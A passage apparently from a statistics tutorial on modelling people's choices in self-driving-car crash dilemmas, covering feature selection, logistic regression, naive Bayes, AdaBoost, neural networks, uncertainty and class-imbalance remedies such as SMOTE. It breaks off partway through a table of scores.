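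The designers might enter the average trust score instead, but the model's prediction for that score can differ from the average of its predictions across the population. Suppose half the population scores 1 for trust and changes lanes 90% of the time, while the other half scores 5 and changes lanes 20% of the time. Overall, people change lanes 55% of the time. A logistic regression fitted to these people gives a 60% probability of changing lanes at the average score of 3, which nobody has. A model trained without the trust column would give 55%.

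Trust and distraction scores are still worth collecting, because they may help researchers find the rows labelled "stayed" in which the person did not really make a choice. Other traits may not be worth collecting. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* found that impulsiveness had no effect on how often students chose the option with fewer harmed, but that they chose it more often when they had more time. The study had only 31 students, though, so it could have missed a weak or moderate effect of impulsiveness.

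### Using a flexible model to find missing features

Researchers with enough data can also search for features that they failed to think of. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, extended their earlier work into a procedure for doing this and tried it on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions. They begin with a readable model, in which each group of pedestrians has a value:

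value of a group = sum of its characters' weights + any penalties

probability of saving the left group = e^L / (e^L + e^R)

Here L and R are the values of the left and right groups. The model has only 22 numbers to learn: a weight for each of the 20 types of character, a penalty if the car must swerve to save the group, and a penalty if the group is crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues then proceed as follows:

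1. They train a neural network, with over 3,000 internal numbers, on the same information.
2. They list the dilemmas in which the predictions of the two models differ most.
3. They look through the list for something that these dilemmas have in common, and write it down as a new feature.
4. They add the feature to the readable model, fit it again, and repeat the comparison until the two models perform about equally well.

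It may seem odd to compare the readable model with another model instead of with people's actual choices. The reason is noise. Let y be the data, f the true pattern and g the readable model's prediction. If y is f plus random noise with variance σ², then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

so part of every gap between model and data is noise. In a data set with a huge number of different dilemmas, the biggest gaps are likely to be mostly noise. Replacing the data with the network's predictions replaces this noise with the network's own error, which shrinks as the data set grows. Agrawal and colleagues take the switch to be worthwhile once the network predicts better than the readable model.

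Inventing a feature to explain the largest gap between the data and the network's predictions would probably have made the model worse. In that dilemma, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. The data record 99.4% of 649 respondents as choosing to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so, and the network predicted 16.8% for this one. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but chance could hardly produce it with 649 respondents. A recording error or a program that clicked automatically seems more likely.

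The gaps between the two models were more informative. In one dilemma from the earlier paper, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. Among visitors to the website, 78% saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the readable model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. Several other large gaps also involved a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added one feature for dilemmas that pit humans against animals and another for those that pit the old against the young.

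These were two of the six contrasts that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four. In later rounds they separated out groups such as doctors and pregnant women, and let the effect of each contrast depend on the crossing signal and on which group the car was heading for. After four rounds, accuracy had risen from 0.756 to 0.768 and AUC from 0.814 to 0.830, compared with 0.768 and 0.833 for the network. The overall gain was only about one percentage point, but the original model had made large errors in particular kinds of crash, such as choosing to save the cat.

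Agrawal and colleagues also calculated upper limits of 0.804 for accuracy and 0.890 for AUC. They used a table like the four-row table of majorities, but with one row for each dilemma. They built and scored the table on the same answers, so the limits overstate what a model could achieve on new answers, especially for dilemmas that few people saw.

#### Letting a program choose

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues tried an automatic method. They gave a model 1,562 features, made up of the basic ones and their combinations, and repeatedly removed those whose weights could plausibly be zero. After 14 rounds, 181 features remained. Accuracy went from 0.757 to 0.758 and AUC from 0.816 to 0.819. The method was good at discarding useless features, but its final scores were lower than the hand-built model's scores after its first round.

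The automatic method could not find the features that mattered because it only considered combinations of at most three basic features. To recognise that a dilemma is between humans and animals, a model must check that one group contains no animals and the other no humans, which involves nearly all of the 20 character types at once. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that their contrasts are at least as complex as 20-way combinations.

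The hand-built model's published list has 211 weights, more than the automatic method kept, and it is less readable than its formula suggests. Visitors' preference for humans over animals appears in a weight of 1.034 for humans in any contest with animals, while the individual weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are almost equal. Reading one weight in isolation can therefore be very misleading.

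This procedure does not work for small experiments, because it needs a network that predicts better than the readable model. In the earlier paper by Agrawal and colleagues, the network did so only with more than about 100,000 decisions. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a similar pattern in competitions to predict how people choose between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models designed by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning, unless researchers gave the machine-learning models features based on psychological theory. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won. The Waterloo data contain only 12 different scenarios, so its researchers would do better to choose a few features for good reasons than to rely on a flexible algorithm to discover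 them.

#### Checking the new features on new people

Any search for patterns in a large data set will produce some that are due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore published predictions based on three of their discoveries, then tested them on 2,086 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

The readable model had made errors when the only humans at risk were criminals, because visitors to the website did not extend their usual preference for humans to criminals. The clearest result was that the new participants did not do so either. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, with a dog in the other lane, 88% saved a homeless man but only 65% saved a criminal. Participants saved criminals significantly less often than other humans in all 18 comparisons.

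Another experiment tested whether people excuse a child for crossing illegally when the child is alone, but not when an adult is with the child. Agrawal and colleagues report that three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, but the differences in their printed table are the opposite of those predicted. In the version with male characters and the car heading for the young side, website visitors saved the illegally crossing child 64% of the time when he was alone and 52% of the time when an adult was with him. The table for the new participants gives 64% and 71%. Its column headings may have been swapped.

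The remaining experiment covered crossings without a signal. People treated these as halfway between legal and illegal crossing when the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but when it was heading for a man or a large person, they saved that person less often than the halfway point. With no signal, 14% saved a man in the car's path instead of a woman in the other lane, compared with an average of 25% for legal and illegal crossing. All eight results in this experiment matched the predictions.

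These experiments used the same kind of picture as the website, so they support the features as descriptions of how people respond to such pictures. Ho and Griffiths argue that making features explicit is likely to help people decide how to design and regulate autonomous vehicles. For example, a vehicle could not detect whether someone is a criminal, and few designers would want to use that feature, but they can only reject it if they know the model uses it. The same preference is harder to find in the neural network, where it is spread across thousands of numbers.

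## Choosing and fitting the classifier

After choosing the features, researchers must decide how the classifier combines them. The models in this field range from regressions with a handful of weights to neural networks with thousands. A more complex model can represent more patterns, including ones that occur only by chance in the training data, so complexity helps only when the real pattern is complicated and there are enough data to learn it.

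### Logistic regression as a value-of-life model

The readable model of the Moral Machine data is a value-of-life model, one that gives each kind of potential victim a weight and predicts that people will spare the higher total. In its formula, e^L / (e^L + e^R), L and R are the two groups' totals. Dividing the top and bottom by e^L gives

probability of saving the left group = 1 / (1 + e^−(L − R))

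which is the formula for logistic regression. Only the difference between the totals matters. For example, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, estimated a weight of 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference is 0.64, e^−0.64 is 0.527, and 1 / 1.527 is 0.655, so the model predicts that 65.5% of people would save the boy. Adding ten to both weights would change nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to say that a boy is worth 30% more than a man because 2.76 is 30% more than 2.12.

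Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose ten people choose between the boy and the man, and eight save the boy. If each person saves the boy with probability p, the probability of these ten answers is p⁸(1 − p)², which is highest when p is 0.8. The fitted difference between the weights is then ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. With more kinds of victim, a program searches for all the weights at once. If all ten people save the boy, a larger difference always fits slightly better, so no finite value is best. Most programs therefore penalise large weights, a technique called regularisation.

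The model puts everything relevant about a victim on a single scale. If 73% of people save a boy rather than a man, and 73% save a man rather than a dog, the weights differ by one in each pair. The boy's and the dog's weights therefore differ by two, so the model must predict that 88% save the boy rather than the dog. It cannot represent a population that prefers the boy to the man, the man to the dog, and the dog to the boy.

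### Testing the single scale in virtual reality

Sütfeld and colleagues tested this assumption at Osnabrück University in Germany. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat at the wheel of a car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from a wall of fog, one in each lane, and the participant could use the arrow keys to choose a lane until the car was about 15 metres from the obstacles. The 17 obstacles included inanimate objects, animals, people and groups, and an empty lane served as a control. Participants had four seconds to choose in the slow condition and one second in the fast condition, with nine trials in each.

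Nine trials are too few to fit a model to one person, so the researchers pooled everyone's choices. After exclusions they had 101 people and 909 trials per condition. They compared three logistic regressions:

- The pairing model has a separate weight for each of the 153 possible pairs of obstacles, so it can represent any pattern of preferences, including circular ones.
- The obstacle model has one weight per obstacle, which makes it a value-of-life model.
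- The cluster model has one weight for each of five categories: empty lane, objects, animals, humans, and groups.

All three models also had terms for a general preference for one lane and for the lane in which the car started. The researchers tried removing these terms from the cluster model. They scored the models by ten-fold cross-validation and by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each parameter it fits. A lower BIC is better.

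| Model | Numbers fitted | Accuracy, slow | Accuracy, fast | BIC, slow | BIC, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% | 1,349 | 1,564 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% | 557 | 771 |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% | 497 | 691 |
| Cluster, starting lane only | 6 | 91.2% | 80.5% | 492 | 685 |
| Cluster, neither lane term | 5 | 86.4% | 82.3% | 500 | 679 |

The pairing model is the most flexible but is less accurate than the obstacle model. It has only about six trials for each pair, so it also fits chance patterns in the choices. In the slow condition, for example, it ranks the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. The obstacle model instead estimates the goat's weight from every trial with a goat.

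The researchers balanced the lanes, so these accuracies do not come from class imbalance. A classifier that always predicted "left" would be right about half the time. Many of the choices were easy, however, and this accounts for much of the accuracy. The cluster model uses only the general pattern that people spare groups before single humans, humans before animals, and animals before objects, yet it predicts 829 of the 909 slow trials correctly. The obstacle model, which also distinguishes a boy from a man and a dog from a goat, predicts 833 correctly. The experiment therefore shows that one scale is enough to predict whether people hit a person or an animal, but it provides little evidence about the more controversial choices between two people.

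The few direct comparisons between adults suggest a problem with the single scale. The man's weight is slightly higher than the woman's (2.12 against 1.79), so the obstacle model predicts that participants would sacrifice the man 41.8% of the time. They did so in four of five slow trials. Even if the model were right, participants would sacrifice the man in at least four of five trials about 10% of the time, so Sütfeld and colleagues sensibly treat the discrepancy as a lead for future research.

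The researchers also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model's predictions in more than half of their trials, which slightly inflated the models' accuracy. If the obstacle model had been wrong in at least half of these people's slow trials, keeping them would have reduced its accuracy from 91.6% to roughly 89% or 90%.

#### What the lane and the clock do to the weights

When both obstacles belong to the same category, the cluster model's prediction depends only on the lane terms. In the slow condition, the starting lane had a weight of −0.47, which Sütfeld and colleagues interpret as a reluctance to switch. That would mean people stayed in their lane 62% of the time when the obstacles were equally valuable. Under the printed formula, a negative weight means the opposite, so there is probably a sign error somewhere. Removing both lane terms lowers accuracy by almost five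 percentage points in the slow condition but improves it in the fast condition.

The obstacle weights spanned half as wide a range in the fast condition as in the slow one. This could mean that hurried people care less about the difference between a person and an object, but more frequent mistakes would have the same effect. When one lane was empty, participants still hit the obstacle in 2.8% of slow trials and 12.0% of fast ones. Suppose that two obstacles differ by four on the scale, so that 98% of people want to spare the more valuable one, and that 12% of keypresses are mistakes. Then only 87% of the recorded choices spare it, and a regression estimates the difference as 1.9 instead of 4. Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell weaker preferences from more frequent mistakes.

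In the Waterloo study, about half of the participants seem to have left an empty lane to drive into five people. Sütfeld's participants made this kind of mistake far less often, even with one second to react. They could steer in both directions and had to complete a training run without hitting anything.

Logistic regression has the practical advantage that people can inspect and change its weights. In a *Response* to a commentary, Sütfeld and colleagues argue that designers could modify the weights or remove some factors to comply with the law.

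### Naive Bayes

Gaussian naive Bayes works backwards from the choices to the features. For each label, it records how common the label is and the mean and spread of every feature among the people with that label. For a new person, it multiplies:

probability of a label ∝ share of people with that label × likelihood of feature 1 given the label × likelihood of feature 2 given the label × …

Each likelihood comes from a bell curve. The model is called "naive" because it multiplies the likelihoods as if the features were independent among people with the same label. Suppose that 20% of people stay in their lane, so the odds of staying are 0.25, and that low trust and old age are each three times as common among those who stay as among those who don't. For an older person with low trust, the model multiplies 0.25 by 3 twice, which gives odds of 2.25, or a 69% probability of staying. But if the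 older people are the same people who have low trust, the second feature adds no information and the model should multiply by 3 only once. The correct odds are then 0.75, or a 43% probability, so the model predicts the wrong label.

Singh and colleagues favoured this model in their 2025 follow-up. If they entered age in years, the bell curve was a poor fit, because the average of their two age groups is in the late forties, where they had no participants. A model can still classify well with badly wrong probabilities, as long as they fall on the correct side of one half. *Application and design of a decision-making model in ethical dilemma*, a study of self-driving cars, compared naive Bayes with three variants that relax the independence assumption. The best variant classified 37 of 40 test dilemmas correctly (92.5%), but with so few dilemmas the 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to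 97%.

### AdaBoost, step by step

AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", combines many weak classifiers into a stronger one. *Classification of Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Driving* used decision stumps as the weak classifiers, with 100 rounds of boosting. A stump is a decision tree with a single split, such as "predict 'changed lane' if the time to collision is above 1.5 seconds".

Take ten invented cases, A to J, which start with a weight of 0.1 each. The algorithm chooses a stump, which misclassifies A, B and C:

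1. The error is the total weight of the misclassified cases, here 0.3.
2. The stump's vote in the final decision is ½ ln((1 − error) / error). This gives ½ ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.42. A stump with an error of 0.1 would get a vote of 1.10, and one with an error of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, would get zero.
3. The algorithm multiplies the weights of A, B and C by e^0.42, or 1.53, and the other seven weights by e^−0.42, or 0.65. Each of the two sets now has a total weight of 0.458.
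4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A, B and C now have 0.167 each and the other seven have 0.071 each.

The three misclassified cases now hold half of the total weight. This happens after every round, whatever the error, so repeating the last stump would be no better than guessing and the algorithm has to find a different split. It might continue like this:

| Round | Misclassified cases | Error | Vote |
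|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.300 | 0.42 |
| 2 | D, E | 0.143 | 0.90 |
| 3 | F, G, H | 0.125 | 0.97 |

For a new case, the algorithm adds up the votes for each label and predicts the label with the higher total. On case D, the first and third stumps are right, and their votes total 1.39, against 0.90 for the second stump. The combined classifier gets all ten cases right, although no single stump gets more than eight.

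Reweighting cannot separate people whose features are identical, such as the 50 older drivers, of whom 45 changed lanes and five stayed. The first classifier predicts "changed lane" for all of them, with an error of 0.1. After the update, the five who stayed have half the total weight. Any later classifier must also make the same prediction for all 50, so its error is 0.5 and its vote has zero weight. AdaBoost increases the weight of misclassified cases whatever their label, unlike a common remedy for class imbalance, which gives extra weight to every case with the rarer label.

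#### Curves and interactions

Boosted stumps can represent curves that a basic logistic regression cannot. A regression with a single weight for age can only predict that people become steadily more likely, or steadily less likely, to change lanes as they get older. Stumps that split at 30 and 65 can together predict that middle-aged people differ from both the young and the old.

In an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, time pressure might affect older drivers but not younger ones. A regression can represent this only if the researcher adds a term for the combination. Boosting with deeper trees can learn it from the data, because a tree can split on age and then split only the older group by time to collision.

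The Waterloo article recommends boosting partly because it captures interactions, but boosting with stumps cannot capture them. Each stump uses one feature, so the final total is one number for the person's age plus another for their gender, and so on. Suppose that young men and older women change lanes, young women and older men stay, and a positive total means "changed lane". The totals for a young man and an older woman would both have to be positive, and those for a young woman and an older man both negative. But each pair contains one young person, one older person, one man and one woman, so the two pairs' totals must add up to the same number, and no set of stumps can produce these predictions.

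Boosting needs several features that vary, preferably with many values each. If only age group and gender vary within a Waterloo scenario, a stump has one possible split on each, so boosted stumps can represent only the same rules as an ordinary logistic regression. Deeper trees would add little, since a regression with one extra term for the combination of age group and gender can already fit all four groups separately. AdaBoost and logistic regression should score about the same on these inputs, so the large gap between their accuracies in the one-second (5-1) scenario must have some other cause.

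### Neural networks

A neural network builds its own features and then applies a logistic regression to them. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the commonest design, replaces negative results with zero. The pattern that defeats the stumps needs only two such units. Let y be 1 for a young person and 0 for an older one, and m be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman:

unit 1 = max(0, y + m − 1)

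unit 2 = max(0, 1 − y − m)

The two units add up to 1 for young men and older women and to 0 for everyone else, so a regression on that sum can separate the groups. But training also has to estimate the weights inside the units, which takes far more data than estimating a few regression weights.

Agrawal and colleagues' Moral Machine network had three layers of 32 units and 42 inputs: 20 characters on each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal. Adding the website's six contrasts as inputs improved its predictions on small data sets but not on large ones, apparently because the network had learned the contrasts from the original inputs when it had enough data. Adding the same contrasts to the regression raised its accuracy to 77.1%, within 0.3 points of the network's.

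#### A network trained on simulated people

In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) trained a deep network on simulated participants' choices in dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. Each participant had 18 weights, for features such as youth, pregnancy and crossing illegally, and faced 13 random dilemmas. A program then generated the choices with the logistic formula. The average weights were loosely based on estimates for Danish visitors to the Moral Machine website.

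Wiedeman and colleagues wanted to compare the network with a hierarchical Bayesian model that Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). That model estimates separate weights for each person and assumes that these weights follow a bell curve around the group's average. Wiedeman and colleagues created one population that satisfied this assumption and five with increasingly skewed weights but the same averages and correlations. They trained the network on eight choices from each of up to 2,000 participants and tested it on 1,000 others.

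The network outperformed the Bayesian model when the weights were skewed, even though only the Bayesian model was given each test participant's answers to eight other dilemmas. Giving the network those answers too made no significant difference. The Bayesian model always outperformed a model that used only the eight answers.

Wiedeman and colleagues say their results inspire "much needed confidence" in using deep networks to create moral agents. The simulation shows that such a network can learn a population's typical choices from 16,000 examples, but not that real people choose this way, because the researchers generated every choice with their own formula. The network's advantage over the Bayesian model also depends on how skewed real people's weights are, which a simulation cannot measure.

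Sütfeld and colleagues used logistic regression, and Wiedeman and colleagues had no human data. The Waterloo classification article incorrectly cites both studies as examples of deep neural networks that learned moral preferences from human data.

### Reporting how uncertain the weights are

All of these models return a probability, but a best estimate of 65.5% for saving the boy does not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose the difference of 0.64 between the boy and the man has a standard error of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from −0.34 to 1.62, which corresponds to probabilities between 42% and 83%. The data would be compatible with anything from a mild preference for the man to a strong preference for the boy.

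Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, explored the problem using choices from another Osnabrück experiment. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had put 216 people in a virtual car travelling at 36 km/h, with four seconds to choose a lane, and analysed the choices of 189. Each participant faced 24 dilemmas in five sets:

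| Set | What participants chose between | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One adult or two, four or six | 94% to 96% spared the larger group |
| Age | A child, an adult, an old man or a kneeling adult, in pairs | Most spared the younger person |
| Pavement | One adult on the pavement or two to seven on the road | Most spared the larger group |
| Age and pavement | Adults on the pavement or children on the road | Most spared the children |
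| Self-sacrifice | Driving into a chasm or into two to seven adults | Self-sacrifice was most consistent with five or more adults at risk |

The kneeling adult was as tall as the child, so the researchers could check that participants were responding to age and not just to size.

For the pavement and self-sacrifice sets, Faulhaber and colleagues used a model even simpler than a regression. They assumed that each person spares the group on the road once it reaches that person's threshold size. Only 2.6% of choices in the pavement set and 5.2% in the self-sacrifice set were inconsistent with such a threshold. These low rates are weaker evidence for the model than they may seem, because they fitted the thresholds to the same choices, and anyone who always makes the same choice fits a threshold perfectly.

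Sivill fitted a version of Kim's hierarchical model to these data, with six weights per person: self-preservation, childhood, middle age, old age, kneeling and being a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues had reported the single most probable value of each weight. Sivill instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples possible sets of weights, drawing the more probable sets more often. The 5,000 recorded sets show the range of plausible values for each weight as well as its centre.

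Sivill's model predicted 82% of the choices not used to fit it, and outperformed one that gave all six features equal weight. More importantly, the results depended on the priors, a Bayesian model's starting assumptions about the weights. Kim and colleagues had assumed that people's weights lie close to the group's average. When Sivill allowed the weights to vary more widely, accuracy improved significantly. Another combination of priors gave the highest accuracy on one split of the data but was less consistent across the others.

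The highest overall accuracy, 85.5%, came from a prior that used the participants' own opinions. Participants rated statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others" from one to seven, and Sivill shifted each person's expected weights towards their ratings. But accuracy varied widely between splits, and 85.5% was the best of several attempts. Participants also gave their ratings after the driving task, so they may have adjusted their opinions to match their choices, whereas a vehicle would have to ask its owner beforehand.

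A range of plausible weights still accounts for only some of the uncertainty, because it assumes that the features and the formula are right and that the researchers have interpreted the labels correctly. Some of Faulhaber's participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, and one drove into the group instead of the chasm for that reason. In a fitted model, that choice would count as evidence that he valued his own life more than theirs, and more choices like it would narrow the range of weights without correcting the error.

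A careful report would give an interval for each weight and predicted probability, and include results under at least one other reasonable prior. If a preference appears under one prior but not another, the data are too weak to establish it.

### When to accept a more complex model

Researchers can start by tabulating the base rate for each scenario, which gives the accuracy of a constant classifier. They can then fit a logistic regression with a few features chosen in advance, plus any interactions they have reason to expect. They should replace the regression with a boosted or neural model only if that model predicts better for people and scenarios absent from the training data, by more than sampling error could explain.

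To check whether a difference in accuracy between two models could be luck, researchers can count the test choices that only one of them predicts correctly. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these choices. As a rough rule, the difference between the two counts needs to exceed twice the square root of their total. Suppose there are 100 test choices, and AdaBoost alone is right on nine and the regression alone on four. AdaBoost's accuracy is five percentage points higher, but twice the square root of 13 is 7.2, so the gain could easily be luck. With 1,000 test choices and counts of 90 and 40, the gain is still five points, but the difference of 50 is well above the threshold of 23.

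By this rule, the gain in accuracy from Sütfeld's obstacle model does not justify its 13 extra numbers. It was right on four more slow trials than the cluster model, a margin that would fail the test even if the models had disagreed on no other trials. The Moral Machine network passes easily. Its advantage of 1.1 percentage points over the original regression is about 27,000 of the 2.5 million test choices, and the threshold would be only about 3,200 even if the models had disagreed on every choice. Adding six contrasts to the regression reduces the network's advantage to 0.3 points. That is still too large to be chance, but a designer might reasonably give it up for a model whose weights people can read.

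The rule treats every choice as independent, which makes the gain look more certain than it is when the same people answer many questions. It is safer to calculate the gain separately for each person, or for each scenario left out of training, and see how much it varies. In the Waterloo study, leaving out one scenario at a time would give only 12 gains, however many people took part. Researchers who try several complex models should also set aside data from some people and scenarios until they have chosen one, because the best of several scores on the same test data will usually overstate how well that model predicts new choices.

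## Training and scoring when most people choose alike

If 92 of 100 people in a crash dilemma change lanes and eight stay, a constant classifier that always predicts "changed lane" has an accuracy of 0.92. Its recall is 1 for "changed lane" and 0 for "stayed". Researchers often summarise both classes with a macro-average, the unweighted mean of the scores for each class, so the eight people who stayed count as much as the 92 who did not. The constant classifier's macro-averaged recall is 0.50, whatever the base rate.

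Many articles also report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a share p of people make the more common choice, the constant classifier has a precision of p and a recall of 1 for that choice, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Its F1 for the other choice is 0. Averaging the two gives

macro-averaged F1 = p / (1 + p)

which is 0.92 / 1.92, or 0.48, in this example. The value rises from 0.33 when people divide evenly to almost 0.50 when nearly everyone agrees.

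Precision for "stayed" is undefined because the model never predicts "stayed", so the formula divides zero by zero. By default, the *precision_recall_fscore_support* function in the Python library scikit-learn uses 0 and issues a warning, which makes the macro-averaged precision 0.46. The user can instead leave the class out of the average, which gives 0.92, or count its precision as 1, which gives (1 + p) / 2, or 0.96. With this last option, a model that cannot identify a single person who stayed gets a very high precision score. *Classification of Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Driving* reports exactly the scores this option would give for logistic regression in the one-second (0-5) scenario: 0.92 for accuracy, 0.96 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.48 for F1.

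### Getting a model to predict the rare choice

A model can score the same as a constant classifier and still have learned something. Suppose 20 of the 100 people are novice drivers, and 5 of them stay in their lane, as do 3 of the other 80. A model that learns these shares gives each novice a 25% probability of staying and everyone else 3.75%. Both are below one half, so it predicts "changed lane" for all 100. But its AUC is 0.73, because it ranks the novices as more likely to stay.

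The cheapest remedy is to move the threshold. If the model predicts "stayed" whenever the probability of staying exceeds 8%, the overall share who stay, it makes these predictions:

| | Model predicts "changed lane" | Model predicts "stayed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person changed lane | 77 | 15 | 92 |
| Person stayed | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Recall for "stayed" rises from 0 to 0.63, and macro-averaged recall rises from 0.50 to 0.73. But accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.82, and three out of four predictions of "stayed" are wrong.

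Choosing a threshold also implies a view about which mistakes are worse. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) explains that doctors who treat everyone with a risk above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. By the same reasoning, researchers who use a threshold of 8% accept up to 11.5 false predictions of "stayed" for each correct one. A doctor can defend such a ratio by comparing the harm of a missed tumour with that of an unnecessary operation. Researchers who predict choices in crash dilemmas have no obvious comparison of this kind, so they should at least explain why they want to find the people who stayed.

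Class weights achieve a similar result by changing the training. The usual formula divides the number of people by twice the size of the class, so each person who stayed gets a weight of 100 / 16, or 6.25, and each person who changed lanes gets 100 / 184, or 0.54. Each class then has a total weight of 50. The weighted share who stay is 79% among the novices and 31% among the others, so with the usual threshold of one half, the model predicts "stayed" for the same 20 novices as before. The weights multiply everyone's predicted odds of staying by 92 / 8, or 11.5, which does not affect the ranking or the AUC. The two methods match only approximately for models that cannot fit every group's share exactly.

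Random oversampling copies the records of the eight people who stayed until there are 92, with 11 or 12 copies of each. This is much like weighting, but a flexible model may memorise those eight people, and the standard errors will be too small if a regression counts the 184 rows as 184 people. Random undersampling discards 84 of the 92 people who changed lanes, which leaves only 16 people to learn from.

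#### People who are 0.4 old

SMOTE, short for "synthetic minority over-sampling technique", creates new cases instead of copies. For a rare case x, it picks one of the most similar rare cases, x′, usually from the nearest five, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

new case = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ random between 0 and 1

This is reasonable for a feature such as speed, since a car can travel at 44 km/h as well as at 40 or 50. It makes less sense for categories. Suppose a table records age group as 0 for young and 1 for old, and gender as 0 for women and 1 for men. If a young man (0, 1) and an older man (1, 1) both stayed, SMOTE with λ = 0.4 creates a man whose age group is 0.4, which is neither young nor old.

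Van den Goorbergh and colleagues note that SMOTE is meant for continuous variables, and suggest either rounding or using a version for mixed data. Rounding removes the impossible people, but if every feature is 0 or 1, it amounts to ordinary oversampling. Each new case becomes a copy of one of the original two, because λ is the same for every feature.

#### Whether the remedies improve the ranking

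*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six kinds of model. Across the 636 comparisons, SMOTE gave a higher G-mean, the square root of the product of the two classes' recalls, in 83.5% of cases, but a higher AUC in only 49.7%. G-mean rises whenever a model loses some recall on the common class but gains proportionally more on the rare one, which can also be done by moving the threshold. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, a threshold tuned on the training data gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

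SMOTE may still help weaker models. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of decision trees from 0.81 to 0.88. The benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles or tuned thresholds.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedies on a larger scale, using data from 605,842 patients in ten clinical datasets. Balancing the classes lowered AUC by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. Crash dilemmas may differ from medical records, but researchers who want more predictions of "stayed" should try moving the threshold first.

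### Copies in the test data

Researchers who resample must split the data first, then resample only the training part of each split. If they instead copy the eight people who stayed until they fill 92 rows, and only then divide the data into five folds, nearly every copy in a test fold will have an identical copy in the training data. A model that memorises its training data can then classify these copies correctly. Using SMOTE before the split can cause a subtler leak, because a new case in the training data may be interpolated between two people, one of whom is in the test data.

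Even a model that memorises nothing scores better, because half of the test data now consists of people who stayed. The model that predicts "stayed" for novices still identifies 63% of the people who stayed, but this is now about 58 of 92 rows, while the number of people it wrongly predicts stayed is still 15. Its precision for "stayed" has risen from 0.25 to 0.79, although it still uses the same rule.

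Software manuals warn against resampling data before splitting it into training and test sets. imbalanced-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, part of the manual for a Python library, explains that this makes performance look better than it is. The R package described in tidymodels' *Common pitfalls* resamples only the training data by default. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies that apply resampling do so before splitting, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. They took a random sample of such studies and examined the full text of 110, with AI systems coding the texts and the authors checking some of the codes. They also cite Vandewiele and colleagues (2021), who found more than 20 studies on premature birth with near-perfect scores that fell sharply when the data were split first.

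Researchers should also choose the threshold using only the training data. If they try several thresholds on the test data and report the best score, that score will usually be higher than the classifier would get on new data.

### What balancing does to the probabilities

A model trained on balanced classes gives probabilities for an imaginary population in which half of the people stay. To convert them back, researchers reverse the change in the odds:

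original odds = balanced odds × (share who stay / share who change lanes)

If the balanced model gives someone a 50% probability of staying, the balanced odds are 1. The original odds are 8 / 92, or 0.087, which is a probability of 8%. The same conversion turns the novices' 79% back into 25%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues observed a distortion of this size in medical data. They trained logistic regressions to predict malignancy using data from 2,695 women with ovarian tumours, 518 of which were malignant. At the usual threshold, a model trained on the original data identified 31% of the malignant tumours in the test data and 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the training data gave similar results to lowering the threshold to 19.2%. Both approaches identified 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and 74% to 78% of the benign ones.

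But the balanced models greatly overestimated the risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the log-odds of every prediction to correct predictions that are too high or too low overall. The intercept was 0.06 for the model trained on the original data, close to the ideal of zero, and between −1.32 and −1.50 for the balanced models. The odds formula predicts −ln(2,177 / 518), or −1.44, for the balanced models.

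Two scores are sensitive to such errors. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person stayed and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better for both. These are the scores for the 100 people in the example:

| Predicted probability of staying | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
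|---|---|---|---|
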